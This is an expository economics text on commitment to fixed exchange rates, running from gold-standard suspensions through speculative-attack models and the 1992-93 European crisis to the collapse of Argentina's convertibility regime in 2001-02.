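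American investors had similar reasons for doubt. From 1862, Congress issued greenbacks, paper notes with no set date for conversion into gold. It began to withdraw them in 1866 but gave up two years later, when falling prices caused an outcry. In 1875 it passed, by a majority of one, an act that restored payment in gold from January 1879. Bordo and Kydland nevertheless report evidence that the market expected a return at the old parity. Bonds that paid in greenbacks yielded less than bonds that paid in gold, which makes sense only if investors thought the greenback would rise against gold. The economist Charles Calomiris estimates that investors forecast this rise accurately in most half-years between 1869 and 1878. One of the two exceptions was the first half of 1876, when a presidential election put the return in doubt.

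If keeping the promise built credibility, a country should have found it easier to borrow in its next war. Britain paid for 40.5 percent of its war spending with bonds from 1793 to 1815 and 64.4 percent from 1914 to 1918, and Bordo and Kydland suggest that its return to gold at the old price in 1821 may have helped. The comparison is weak evidence, because a century of economic growth and financial development separated the two wars. The United States also returned to gold at the old price, but they note that it did not pay for a larger share of its spending with debt and paper money in the First World War than in the Civil War.

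Italy offers a contrasting case. It adopted the gold standard in 1865, suspended it in 1866 to pay for a war with Austria, and stayed off gold until 1883 while running large budget deficits. In those years Italian government bonds yielded on average over 2 percentage points more than French ones. The gap was close to zero from 1884 to 1894, when Italy was back on gold. Italy then suspended again, but the gap fell to about half a percentage point after 1902 even though Italy had not returned to gold. Money growth was low at the time, and the budget was often in surplus. Lenders seem to have cared at least as much about how Italy managed its money and budget as about its formal commitment to gold.

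Any parliament could leave the gold standard by changing the law, though Sweden made this difficult by requiring two identical votes with an election in between. Bordo and Kydland attribute other countries' commitment to reputation and the desire to borrow in London. In a footnote they suggest that countries also stayed on gold because few of the people who lost from falling prices could vote. Support for soft money, meaning a permanently cheaper currency, was much weaker in Britain before 1821 than in the United States after the Civil War, where more people could vote and the soft-money side almost won.

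### Leaving gold in the 1930s

The First World War set off the exception in all the leading European economies, but only Britain among them later returned to gold at the old parity. The Bank of England began to push prices down in 1920, and the pound regained its prewar rate of $4.867 in 1925. France returned in 1928 at a fraction of the franc's former value. When Britain left gold again during the financial crisis of 1931, it was not at war and almost nobody proposed going back. Roosevelt devalued the dollar in 1933 to raise prices, and the new gold price of $35 an ounce cut the dollar's gold value by 41 percent. Bordo and Kydland class the devaluation as a clear case of discretion.

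Bordo and Schwartz explain why governments between the wars could not use the old exception. In the threatened crises of 1890 and 1907, private investors had moved money into London because they trusted Britain to keep its promise. By the 1920s voters and politicians had more influence over monetary policy, and investors no longer assumed that convertibility would come first. A government that announced a temporary suspension would have driven capital abroad.

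Leaving gold nevertheless appears to have helped. In *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, Eichengreen and Sachs (1984) compared ten European economies between 1929 and 1935. Their fitted line implies that a country that kept its gold parity would have had industrial output about 15 percent below its 1929 level in 1935, while one whose currency had lost 41 percent of its gold value, as Britain's had, would have had output about 13 percent above that level. They attribute the difference to the cheaper currency, which raised prices relative to wages, made exports more competitive and left central banks free to cut interest rates.

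A straight line fitted to ten countries cannot settle whether devaluation caused recovery, and recovery might have caused devaluation instead. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case, and that the faster-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth can hardly have forced them off the gold standard. They also argue that attitudes to gold came from the 1920s. After the inflation and currency crises of 1922 to 1926, the French public would not contemplate devaluation until 1936. This is their best answer, although a public so afraid of inflation might also have demanded tighter budgets, which would also have held back output.

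The countries that had worked hardest to restore their prewar parities in the 1920s were the quickest to devalue in the 1930s. In Fearon's terms, Britain's deflation before 1925 was a sunk cost, so it did not make leaving the gold standard in 1931 any harder.

Eichengreen and Sachs conclude provisionally that each devaluation hurt other countries by drawing demand away from them, though they think more widespread devaluation would have sped up recovery everywhere. Countries that refused to devalue also harmed their trading partners. *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009) found that countries that stayed on gold used tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls more than those that left it. These governments kept their promise about the currency by restricting trade. The u² in the worked example leaves out the resulting harm because it falls partly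 on foreigners.

Governments did not rebuild the wartime exception after 1945. Bordo and Kydland suggest they may have needed it less, because rising incomes gave them more to tax in an emergency and made a reputation for repaying war debts in gold less valuable.

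## Speculative attacks on commitments that can be abandoned

A trader who suspects a government will devalue its currency can exchange that currency for the central bank's reserves beforehand. If the peg holds, he loses a little in interest and dealing costs, and if it breaks, he can buy the currency back more cheaply. These sales use up the reserves the government needs to maintain the peg, so doubts about a peg can help end it. Economists disagree about how easily this can happen to a government whose policies are otherwise sound.

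Currency crises became more common after the Bretton Woods system collapsed in 1971, and the first generation of models attributed them to monetary or fiscal policies that were incompatible with a fixed exchange rate (Danielsson 2026, *Currency Crisis Models*).

### Why the attack comes before the reserves run out

*A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Paul Krugman, 1979) describes the typical crisis, in which a government's reserves decline gradually until a sudden attack takes the rest, generally well before they would have run out otherwise. Robert Flood and Peter Garber built a simpler, linear version in 1984 that gives the date of the attack.

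In this version the central bank keeps lending to the government to cover its deficits. These loans, called domestic credit, put new money into circulation. While the peg holds, people want to hold a constant amount of money, so they exchange the excess for foreign currency. Reserves therefore fall by as much as credit rises, and the money supply stays at 100.

The attack date depends on the shadow exchange rate, which is the price that foreign currency would have if the reserves were already gone. Write d for the logarithm of domestic credit, μ for its yearly growth and α for the sensitivity of money demand to interest rates. An α of one year means that people hold about 10 percent less money when the annual interest rate rises by 10 percentage points. Without reserves, domestic credit is the whole money supply, so prices and the exchange rate rise at the rate μ. Lenders demand that much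 extra interest, people hold less money by αμ, and the money they no longer want pushes up the price of foreign currency by the same proportion. The logarithm of the shadow rate is therefore

s = d + αμ

Suppose reserves initially cover a third of the money supply (0.4 log points), credit grows by 0.1 log points a year, and α is one year. If the logs of the peg and the money supply are zero, then d = −0.4 + 0.1t after t years, so the shadow rate is −0.3 + 0.1t and reaches the peg at t = 3. The table converts the logarithms into ordinary units and shows what would happen without an attack.

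| Year | Domestic credit | Reserves | Shadow price of foreign currency (peg = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 33 | 74 |
| 1 | 74 | 26 | 82 |
| 2 | 82 | 18 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 111 |

The attack comes in year 3, a year before the reserves would otherwise have run out. Traders who bought all the reserves in year 2 would pay 100 for foreign currency worth 90 once the peg had gone, so nobody attacks then. If everyone waited until year 4, the price would jump from 100 to 111, and anyone who had bought just beforehand would make 11 percent. Each trader would therefore try to buy slightly before the others, which makes the attack happen earlier, at the point where the price would not jump. When the attack comes, interest rates rise by 10 points, people want to hold a tenth less money, and they exchange exactly that amount for the last of the reserves.

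In general, the attack comes after 0.4/μ − α years. Doubling the initial cover to 0.8 or halving the growth of credit would delay it until year 7. If α were four years, traders would attack immediately. A currency board that kept domestic credit constant would never face an attack in this model, because the shadow rate would never reach the peg.

Agenor, Bhandari and Flood (1992), in *Speculative Attacks and Models of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, review extensions to uncertainty, foreign borrowing, capital controls and slow-moving prices. Flood and Garber themselves made a more damaging criticism with Charles Kramer in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* (1995). They pointed out that the standard model assumes central banks let the money supply shrink during an attack, when in fact central banks usually sterilize the attack by replacing the money that traders hand over for reserves. If traders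 in the example expected full sterilization, money would still be 100 after an attack, the shadow price would be 111 from the start, and the peg would collapse immediately. The three economists concluded that the model could not explain episodes such as the fall of the Mexican peso in December 1994, and turned to one in which investors do not treat bonds in different currencies as perfect substitutes.

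### A peg that could have lasted

In these models, traders only hasten a collapse that the government's borrowing has made inevitable. Obstfeld showed in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1986) that even a currency peg that could have lasted indefinitely can collapse if people expect policy to change after it does.

Using the numbers above, suppose that credit is constant and reserves cover 0.05 log points of money, so the peg could last forever, but that the government would expand credit by 10 percent a year if forced off the peg. The shadow price would then be 5 percent above the peg, and an attack that took all the reserves would be profitable. If people instead expected credit to stay constant after a collapse, the shadow price would be 5 percent below the peg, and the same attack would lose money. The government's conduct while the peg lasts is the same in both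 cases, so a perfect record would not protect the peg.

### Governments that choose whether to defend

Governments can usually borrow reserves or raise interest rates, so they rarely abandon a peg just because they have run out of reserves. They abandon it when defending it does more harm than leaving it. Second-generation models treat leaving as a choice, and *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995) bases one such model on high unemployment.

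The earlier inflation example shows how such an attack works. An exit cost above 4 keeps the government from leaving, but only while the public trusts the peg. If people expect 4 percent inflation and build it into their wages, keeping the peg causes a recession with a loss of 32, and leaving reduces the loss to 16.

| Exit cost | If the public expects the peg to hold | If the public expects 4 percent inflation |
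|---|---|---|
| 2 | Government leaves | Government leaves |
| 10 | Government stays | Government leaves |
| 20 | Government stays | Government stays |

With any exit cost between 4 and 16, either expectation proves correct. The government leaves the peg because people expected it to, even though its preferences have not changed and it has not run out of reserves. Fear of a devaluation also makes the peg costlier to defend, because lenders demand higher interest rates, which increase the cost of public debt, put pressure on banks and hurt households with variable-rate mortgages.

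Obstfeld's two-trader game shows how such expectations can depend on what others do. Each trader has 6 units of local money, which he can sell to the central bank for reserves at a cost of 1. If the reserves run out, the price of foreign currency rises by half. The size of the reserves represents how far the government is able or willing to resist.

| Reserves | Neither sells | Only one sells | Both sell |
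|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 each | Seller gains 2, the other 0 | ½ each |
| 10 | 0 each | Seller loses 1, the other 0 | 1½ each |
| 20 | 0 each | Seller loses 1, the other 0 | Each loses 1 |

With reserves of 6, a single trader can buy them all, gain 3 from the devaluation and pay the cost of 1. If both traders sell, each gets 3 units of reserves and gains 1½ before costs. Each trader therefore does better by selling, whatever the other does, so the peg falls. With reserves of 20, even combined sales of 12 cannot exhaust them, so nobody sells.

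With reserves of 10, a trader who sells alone cannot break the peg and loses 1. If both sell, each obtains 5 units of reserves, for a net gain of 1½. Each should therefore sell if he expects the other to sell and hold if he expects the other to hold, and the game does not determine which he will expect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together, and Chamley (2012) describes a fixed exchange rate as "an open invitation" to one. A single trader with all 12 units would need no partner and would attack immediately. Depositors at a bank, or in a whole banking system, face the same choice, as Argentines did in 2001.

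### Private information and a single outcome

The middle case does not explain when an attack happens. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, note that by most accounts the European exchange-rate mechanism was vulnerable for at least two years before its crisis, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Theories that attribute an attack to traders changing their minds do not explain why they changed them.

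In Morris and Shin's model, a government gains a fixed value from keeping its peg. Its cost of defence rises with the share of speculators who sell and falls as the economy gets stronger. They divide economic conditions, or fundamentals, into the three ranges that Obstfeld had emphasized. In the worst range, the government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks. In the best range, a devaluation would be too small to cover a speculator's costs. In the middle range, the peg is "ripe for attack", because it survives if nobody sells and falls if everybody does.

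If all the speculators know the exact state of the economy, the peg can either fall or survive anywhere in the middle range. Morris and Shin instead assume that each speculator sees the state with a small private error. Someone with a very bad reading knows that the peg will fall and sells regardless of what others do. Someone with a slightly better reading knows that many others have probably had very bad ones and will sell, so he sells too. The same reasoning then applies to successively better readings. Similarly, someone with a very good reading will never sell, which makes those with slightly worse readings less willing to sell. Morris and Shin prove that these two chains of reasoning meet at a single point, so there is one critical state of the economy below which the peg always falls and above which it always survives.

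The errors can be tiny because even small ones destroy common knowledge. Suppose the government can sustain its peg when the economy scores above 20 on a scale of 100, and each speculator's reading of that score is accurate to within 1 point. A speculator who reads 22 knows that the peg is sustainable, but another might have read 20 and be unsure. He needs a reading above 23 to know that everyone knows it, and above 25 to know that everyone knows that everyone knows it. Each further level requires 2 more points, so if knowing that the peg is sustainable is the first level, even a speculator who reads 60 can't reach the twenty-first.

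Morris and Shin also gave a formula for the critical state when the errors become very small, but Heinemann (2000), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, found that it holds only if breaking the peg takes exactly half the speculators. His correction has a simple explanation. A speculator on the borderline between selling and holding thinks it equally likely that the share of others who will sell is anything from none to all of them. If a share a must sell to break the peg, he puts the chance of success at 1 − a. When a devaluation would earn him R before a cost of t, he sells if

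(1 − a)R > t

Suppose selling a currency costs a speculator 3 and brings a gain of 10 if the currency is devalued. The peg falls if fewer than 70 percent of the speculators are needed to break it. A peg that takes 80 percent to break is safe, but if the speculators' funds double, 40 percent of them can break it and it falls. If a tax then raises the cost of selling to 7, the peg falls only when fewer than 30 percent are needed, so it is safe again.

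Governments can therefore discourage attacks by limiting the money available to speculators or making it more expensive to sell. Heinemann's correction overturns Morris and Shin's view that direct capital controls would make little difference when speculators were well informed. Making exit more damaging to the government also helps, because the government will endure more before leaving. It then takes more speculators to break the peg, and each is less sure that enough others will join in.

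Morris and Shin put more weight on public announcements, and attribute the calming effect of the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico more to its very public nature than to its size. This emphasis fits poorly with their own model. When everyone knows that everyone knows the state of the economy, both outcomes are possible again throughout the middle range, so an announcement can restore calm only if it also persuades traders to expect calm. In later models that let domestic interest rates respond to trading, several outcomes can return even with private information, because everyone can see the interest rate.

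### The European crisis of 1992–93

When the crisis began, the European Monetary System had gone more than five years without a general realignment, and most members had abolished their remaining capital controls by July 1990 as part of the single market. Until 1990, France and Italy used these controls to limit how easily traders could borrow and sell their currencies. Before a realignment, interest rates on francs and lire rose steeply in offshore markets, while rates at home moved much less. In Heinemann's formula, abolishing the controls reduced the share of speculators needed to break a peg.

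German unification made it harder for other members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism to defend their currency pegs. The German government borrowed heavily to pay for unification, German inflation rose, and the Bundesbank raised its discount rate to 8.75 percent in July 1992. To maintain their pegs, other members had to keep their interest rates high during a slump. In June, Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht treaty, which laid out the path to a single currency, and France was due to vote on it on 20 September.

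Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990 at 2.95 marks to the pound, with a band of 6 percent on either side. Italy devalued the lira by 7 percent on 13 September 1992 and left the mechanism four days later. On 16 September the British government raised its main interest rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15, but sterling stayed at its floor and Britain left that evening. A rise of 5 points in the annual rate is worth about 0.014 percent a day, which would compensate a holder of sterling for the risk of a 10 percent devaluation the next day only if the chance of one were below about 1 in 700. The promise of 15 percent was also hard to believe, because most British mortgages had variable rates and unemployment was near 10 percent.

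Sweden went much further to defend its currency. It was outside the mechanism but had tied the krona to a basket of Community currencies in 1991. On 16 September 1992 its central bank raised its marginal lending rate to 500 percent a year, or about 1.4 percent a day, enough to offset a 10 percent devaluation the next day if the chance of one was below 14 percent. The government and opposition agreed on emergency budget measures, and the krona held. When pressure returned in November, Sweden was in a deep recession and a banking crisis, and it let the krona float.

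The French franc survived an attack in 1992 with large-scale support from the Bundesbank. After another attack in July 1993, ministers widened the permitted band from 2.25 percent to 15 percent on either side of the central rate. The Bundesbank, which gave other members their credibility, had its own escape clause. In 1978 it had secured an understanding with its government that it could stop buying weak currencies if doing so endangered German price stability.

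### Weak economies or self-fulfilling panic?

Those who blame fundamentals start with Italy, where prices had risen faster than in Germany for years without a devaluation to offset the difference. Britain ran a trade deficit even in recession, which suggested that its entry rate had been too high. German unification called for a rise in the mark, which the other members had resisted, so their own prices had to fall relative to German ones. Traders also discriminated between currencies, leaving alone the Dutch guilder after years in which Dutch monetary policy had followed Germany's closely.

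Timing is the main evidence on the other side. Andrew Rose and Lars Svensson found that interest rates gave little sign of an approaching crisis until late August 1992, although unification and Italian inflation were already well known. Traders may have been slow to notice. Barry Eichengreen and Charles Wyplosz argued in *The Unstable EMS* (1993) that lost competitiveness could explain the attack on the lira but not all the others. They pointed to the Maastricht treaty, which required a country to keep its currency within the normal band for two years without devaluing before it could adopt the single currency. They argued that a government forced to devalue by an attack might lose its place, and with it the reason to keep enduring high interest rates. It would then loosen its policy, as the traders had expected.

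Governments' policies after leaving fit both accounts. Britain cut its main interest rate from 10 percent to 6 percent by January 1993. Those who stress panic can argue that it would not have done so without the attack, while those who stress fundamentals can argue that a government with so much to gain from lower rates was bound to leave sooner or later.

Krugman defended the second view during the 1990s. He regarded unemployment as a fundamental, and argued that the theoretical case for self-fulfilling attacks is hard to sustain when everyone can see conditions getting worse. Suppose that a government will have to abandon its peg in year 5 whatever traders do, and that a combined attack could succeed from year 2. Traders would try to sell just before year 5, others would try to sell just before them, and so on until the attack came in year 2, so its timing would not depend on a change of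 mood. If most accounts are right that Europe's pegs were vulnerable for at least two years before anyone broke them, traders cannot have been as certain of the future as this argument assumes.

Morris and Shin's model fits some of the evidence on each side. Fundamentals determine whether a peg falls, but the threshold for collapse can lie well inside the range where the government could have held on. A small deterioration in fundamentals or a small increase in speculators' funds can push the economy past that threshold. They add that news may start an attack if investors interpret it differently, even if nobody thinks it matters in itself. Their examples from 1992 are the uncertainty over Maastricht, German unification and remarks by the Bundesbank. Obstfeld thought recent statistical work supported the practical importance of self-reinforcing mechanisms, although such work has difficulty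 distinguishing a panic from a response to fundamentals that traders could see but economists had failed to measure.

The lira's fall looks like the result of weak economic fundamentals. Leaving was already attractive to Britain and Sweden when sterling and the krona fell, and panic may have determined only the date. The franc is the best evidence that sound policy was not enough to prevent an attack. French inflation was about 2 percent in 1993, less than half the German rate, although unemployment above 11 percent gave traders a reason to doubt that France would keep its interest rates high. After the band widened, the franc fell only a few percent, and it returned close to its old range within months. The wider band raised the most a trader could in principle lose by selling francs at the floor, if the currency then rose to its ceiling, from about 4.5 percent to more than 30 percent. In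 1999 France converted the franc into the euro at a rate equivalent to 3.35386 francs to the mark, the central rate it had kept since January 1987.

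## Argentina's convertibility regime, 1991 to 2002

Britain and Italy left the European exchange-rate mechanism by ministerial decision. Argentina had tried to make its own peg much harder to leave by writing it into the Convertibility Law of March 1991, which also removed most of the central bank's power to create money. The regime lasted almost eleven years and survived one severe test in 1995. It ended with a freeze on bank deposits, a default on the public debt and five presidents in two weeks.

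The fullest official account is the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004). The office worked independently of the IMF's management and criticized it sharply, but it was judging its own institution, and Argentina's government disputed several of its conclusions.

### How the law worked

Argentine consumer prices rose about fiftyfold during 1989 and about fourteenfold during 1990, after several plans to stop inflation had failed. Domingo Cavallo, who became economy minister in January 1991, proposed a rule that left the government little to decide. From 1 April the central bank had to sell dollars to any buyer at 10,000 australes each. In January 1992 a new peso replaced 10,000 australes, so one peso equalled one dollar.

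As under a currency board, the central bank in principle had to back the monetary base (cash plus commercial banks' deposits at the central bank) with foreign reserves. Parties could no longer index peso contracts to inflation, a practice that had carried each year's price rises into the next. In September 1992 a second law made the central bank independent and made price stability its main goal.

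The Convertibility Law let people avoid the peso altogether. It amended the civil code so that debts in dollars had to be repaid in dollars, and from January 1993 banks could offer current accounts in dollars. These changes reassured savers who doubted the peso and encouraged people who earned pesos to borrow in dollars, usually at lower interest rates.

The rule was looser than a classical currency board's. The 1992 law let the central bank count the Argentine government's own dollar bonds as up to a third of the backing, and the bank had no duty to stop the peso from rising above a dollar.

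Monthly inflation fell from 27 percent in February 1991, a rate that would multiply prices more than seventeen times in a year, to 2.8 percent in May. The table's figures come from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. The real exchange rate compares Argentina's prices with those of its trading partners in a common currency, so a higher number means Argentine goods are more expensive.

| Year | Growth of output (%) | Inflation, December to December (%) | Real exchange rate (1990 = 100) | Public debt (% of GDP) |
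|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10.5 | 84.0 | 141 | 34.8 |
| 1992 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 165 | 28.3 |
| 1993 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 178 | 30.6 |
| 1994 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 169 | 33.7 |
| 1995 | −2.8 | 1.6 | 163 | 36.7 |
| 1996 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 163 | 39.1 |
| 1997 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 176 | 37.7 |
| 1998 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 171 | 40.9 |
| 1999 | −3.4 | −1.8 | 178 | 47.6 |
| 2000 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 185 | 50.9 |
| 2001 | −4.4 | −1.5 | 185 | 62.2 |
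| 2002 | −10.9 | 41.0 | 72 | not given |

Inflation fell too quickly between February and May 1991 for the government's other reforms to explain much of the drop. The years of low inflation that followed are harder to attribute to convertibility, because the same plan sold off state companies, opened the economy to imports and removed price controls, and because Brazil ended its own very high inflation in 1994 without such a strict rule. The table also shows the drawback that Giavazzi and Pagano's model predicts. Argentine prices kept rising for some time after the exchange rate stopped moving, which made the country's goods much more expensive abroad by 1993.

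The regime faced its first serious test when Mexico devalued in December 1994 and investors withdrew from Latin America. Argentine bank deposits fell, and output shrank by 2.8 percent in 1995. Two months before a presidential election, the government raised value-added tax from 18 to 21 percent and cut public-sector pay, in a budget adjustment of about 2 percent of GDP. The IMF extended its loan programme. The central bank used the leeway in its rules to help banks that were short of cash, which a strict currency board could not have done. President Carlos Menem won re-election in May, and the economy recovered strongly in 1996.

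Many observers concluded that the regime was now secure. Roberto Lavagna, Argentina's economy minister when the evaluation came out, replied in a statement published with it that the episode proved only that officials had handled the crisis shrewdly. They had also been lucky, because the dollar was fairly weak in the mid-1990s, Brazil was buying more Argentine goods, and foreign capital soon returned.

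### A recession without the usual remedies

These conditions reversed from mid-1998. Russia defaulted in August, and lenders pulled back from emerging markets. Prices of Argentina's commodity exports fell. The dollar rose and took the peso up with it, although the United States accounted for only about 15 percent of Argentina's trade. In January 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, let its currency fall, and a dollar soon cost about 70 percent more in reais.

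A country with a floating currency would have let it depreciate, but Argentina had to wait for wages and prices to fall, and they fell slowly. Between the end of 1998 and the end of 2001, consumer prices fell by about 4 percent, but the real exchange rate rose by 8 percent because the dollar's rise more than offset the deflation. Argentina also traded little for its size. Its exports and imports together came to 16 percent of GDP, against an average of 96 percent for the seven economies with very rigid pegs that the IMF Independent Evaluation Office compares. It therefore needed a large change in relative prices to earn a given amount of extra foreign currency.

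That left the budget as the only tool against the recession, and the government could run a larger deficit only if lenders trusted it to repay. Public debt had risen from 28 to 41 percent of GDP between 1992 and 1998, although the economy grew in every year but one. Official deficits were modest in those years, but courts kept ordering the government to recognize old debts, including unpaid pensions, and payments of this kind added over 2 percent of GDP a year between 1993 and 1999 without appearing in the budget.

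The provinces added to the problem. They spent about as much as the federal government, excluding its transfers to them, but relied on it for much of their revenue, so provincial politicians gained votes by spending without having to raise the taxes. The federal government had to share some taxes with the provinces but could keep others, including payroll taxes. It therefore had a reason to favour the taxes it kept, even though payroll taxes raised labour costs when the country needed to lower them. In 1999 it agreed to pay the provinces a fixed sum regardless of how much it collected, so as the recession deepened, the loss of shared revenue fell on the federal budget alone. Competition within the ruling Peronist party also made it harder to restrain spending. Menem wanted a third term, which the constitution forbade, and his rivals for the nomination used public spending to win support.

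Deflation then made the debt harder to stabilize. In 2000 Argentina's federal and provincial governments together collected slightly more than they spent before interest, but interest of about 4.1 percent of GDP, or roughly 8 percent of the debt, left them with an overall deficit of 3.6 percent of GDP. A country that owes 50 percent of GDP at 8 percent interest can hold its debt steady as a share of GDP with a surplus before interest of 0.5 percent of GDP if GDP measured in pesos grows by 7 percent a year. If GDP shrinks by 2 percent a year, it needs a surplus of about 5 percent. In July 2001 IMF staff estimated that Argentina, whose surplus before interest had not reached 2 percent of GDP in the previous decade, would need 4.5 percent every year through 2006.

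### The IMF's five programmes

The Convertibility Law did not limit government borrowing, so it could last only if somebody else enforced sound budgets, and the IMF was the obvious candidate. It approved loan programmes in 1991, 1992, 1996, 1998 and 2000, each with targets for the deficit. Argentina missed the annual target every year from 1994, sometimes by as much as 2 percent of GDP. The IMF granted waivers, and it relaxed the targets when growth was disappointing but did not tighten them when growth was better than expected. It also let programmes that had gone off track expire and replaced them with new ones. It left the provinces out of its formal targets until 1998, when it added their deficits only as an indicative figure.

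IMF staff objected more often than the public knew. In internal memos in late 1997, they almost unanimously opposed the proposed 1998 programme, at least on the terms then under discussion. Management went ahead, and the staff report to the Executive Board, whose members represent the IMF's shareholder governments, played down or omitted the objections.

Argentina drew no money under the 1998 programme, and its debt to the IMF fell between 1997 and 1999, so the IMF was not paying for the deficits in those years. Its approval mattered because private lenders took it as a reason to lend. IMF officials had doubted in 1991 that convertibility would last, but after 1995 they publicly endorsed it, and in October 1998 the managing director appeared beside Menem and called Argentina's recent record "exemplary". *Lessons from the Crisis in Argentina* (Daseking, Ghosh and colleagues, 2005), published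 by the IMF, described the crisis as all the more troubling because so many people had regarded the country as a model reformer. By the late 1990s a public break with Argentina would have discredited the IMF's own judgment, so the IMF was a weak third party in Schelling's sense.

### The emergency measures of 2001

Fernando de la Rúa won the presidency in October 1999, leading a coalition that had promised to keep convertibility. A year later his vice-president resigned in protest at the cabinet's inaction over bribery allegations, and Argentina lost access to the bond markets. In January 2001 the IMF nearly doubled its loan to $13.7 billion, as part of a package the government advertised as worth almost $40 billion. The plan assumed private lenders would return within a few months. Spreads did fall at first, but by late February the federal deficit was heading for $10 billion instead of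 the agreed $6.5 billion.

The economy minister resigned on 2 March. His successor, Ricardo López Murphy, proposed spending cuts that would have reduced the deficit by about 1 percent of GDP. The cuts met fierce opposition, and he had left office by 19 March. Depositors began withdrawing their money faster. On 20 March de la Rúa brought back Cavallo, the minister who had introduced the peg ten years earlier. Congress gave Cavallo special powers, and he promised to save convertibility.

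He started with the banks. On 9 April the authorities let them count up to 2 billion pesos of government securities towards the liquid funds they had to hold against withdrawals. This gave the government a buyer for its debt, but it replaced some of the banks' liquid funds with loans to a government that the markets already distrusted. Later that month the government replaced the central bank's governor, although the 1992 law was meant to protect the bank from ministers.

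In mid-April Cavallo also asked Congress to tie the peso to an equal mixture of dollars and euros. He hoped to stop the peso from rising with the dollar. The change would take effect only when a euro was worth exactly a dollar, so the switch itself would not alter the peso's value. But investors could now see that Congress might rewrite the rule, and they had to guess what the next revision would contain. Congress passed the bill in June, but the euro did not reach a dollar until July 2002, six months after Argentina had abandoned the peg.

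In early June 2001 the government exchanged about $30 billion of its bonds for new ones that fell due later. This "mega-swap" reduced its immediate payments, but the new bonds yielded almost 10 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds. A debt compounding at 15 percent doubles in five years, and Argentina's economy was shrinking.

The next measure came close to an outright devaluation. From mid-June, exporters of everything except energy received a subsidy, and importers paid a duty, equal to the gap between the dollar peg and the proposed mixture of dollar and euro. With a euro at about 85 cents, the mixture was worth 92.5 cents, so an exporter who earned $100 received about 108 pesos. The Convertibility Law still set the peso at one dollar, but foreign trade now took place at a weaker rate. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that markets read the scheme as an admission that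 the exchange rate was no longer viable.

By July 2001 domestic banks and pension funds would lend the government nothing more. Congress passed a "zero deficit" law, which required the government to cut spending across the board, including public wages and pensions, whenever it expected a shortfall. Spreads on government bonds still reached 16 percentage points by late July. In August Congress also passed a law declaring bank deposits untouchable. Each new promise was meant to make up for the declining credibility of the last.

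The IMF had little influence over these decisions. Cavallo announced most of them without consulting it. Its officials feared that open criticism would set off the collapse, so they publicly endorsed several measures they thought mistaken. In May the Executive Board released another $1.2 billion although Argentina had missed all its fiscal targets for the first quarter. In August the managing director asked selected senior staff about lending more. The optimists among them put the chance of success at 20 to 30 percent, and most of those present opposed the loan. He recommended it anyway, and some participants said this was partly because he feared a backlash against the IMF in Latin America. On 7 September the Board added $8 billion, bringing the total to $22 billion. Two of its members abstained, which was rare.

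Of the new money, $5 billion was available at once and $3 billion was reserved for reducing the debt. Evaluators later calculated that this $3 billion could have bought back only $4 billion of short-term debt or $6 billion of long-term debt. Argentina's external debt exceeded $100 billion at the time.

The governing coalition lost the congressional elections in October. On 1 November the government announced another debt exchange, in which domestic lenders, mostly banks and pension funds, swapped about $42 billion of bonds for loans at much lower interest. In late November depositors withdrew more than $3.6 billion in three days. By then deposits had fallen $15 billion, or 20 percent, since the start of the year.

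On 1 December 2001 the government limited withdrawals to $250 a week from each account and restricted transfers abroad. A peso was still legally worth a dollar, but people could no longer withdraw most of their pesos to exchange them. The same package banned new bank loans in pesos, which pushed borrowers further into dollar debt five weeks before the peg ended.

IMF staff concluded that the federal deficit would exceed its target by $2.6 billion. On 5 December the IMF announced that it could not complete its review of the programme, so it withheld a payment of $1.3 billion. Cavallo resigned on 19 December amid mass protests and a state of emergency, and de la Rúa resigned the next day after demonstrators had died. A new president, Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, announced a partial default on the external debt on 23 December but held office for only a week. Congress elected Eduardo Duhalde on 1 January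 2002, and two days later he announced the end of convertibility.

### Why leaving cost so much

The Public Emergency Law of 6 January 2002 ended the central bank's duty to exchange pesos for dollars at par and let the government set a new rate. It suspended the law that had declared deposits untouchable. It also converted privatized utilities' prices from dollars to pesos, one for one, and cancelled clauses linking them to foreign price indices. These changes to utility prices led many foreign investors to bring arbitration claims. The ban on indexing peso contracts stayed in force.

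Duhalde's government first set the rate at 1.40 pesos to the dollar for foreign trade and let the market set it for everything else. On 3 February it decreed a single floating rate and converted dollar bank balances into pesos, at 1 peso per dollar for loans and 1.40 for deposits. The table shows the effect on balances of $100, before the inflation adjustments the government added.

| Balance of $100 | In pesos after conversion | Worth in dollars on 11 February 2002 (1.8 pesos to the dollar) | Worth in dollars at the end of 2002 (3.4 pesos) |
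|---|---|---|---|
| Owed by a borrower | 100 | 56 | 29 |
| Held by a depositor | 140 | 78 | 41 |

Borrowers who earned pesos escaped ruin, but depositors lost more than half their savings in dollar terms. The government converted dollar deposits into pesos at a higher rate than dollar loans, so a bank with equal amounts of each lost 40 pesos on every $100. The government later gave banks bonds to cover the gap. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office judged that the unequal rates did irreversible damage to the banks. If that is right, Argentina could have left the regime with less damage than it suffered in 2002, because some of the damage came from the way the government left. Output fell by 10.9 percent that year, to nearly 20 percent below its 1998 level, and unemployment passed 20 percent. Prices rose by 41 percent, far short of the hyperinflation that officials had feared, and the economy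 grew by almost 9 percent in 2003.

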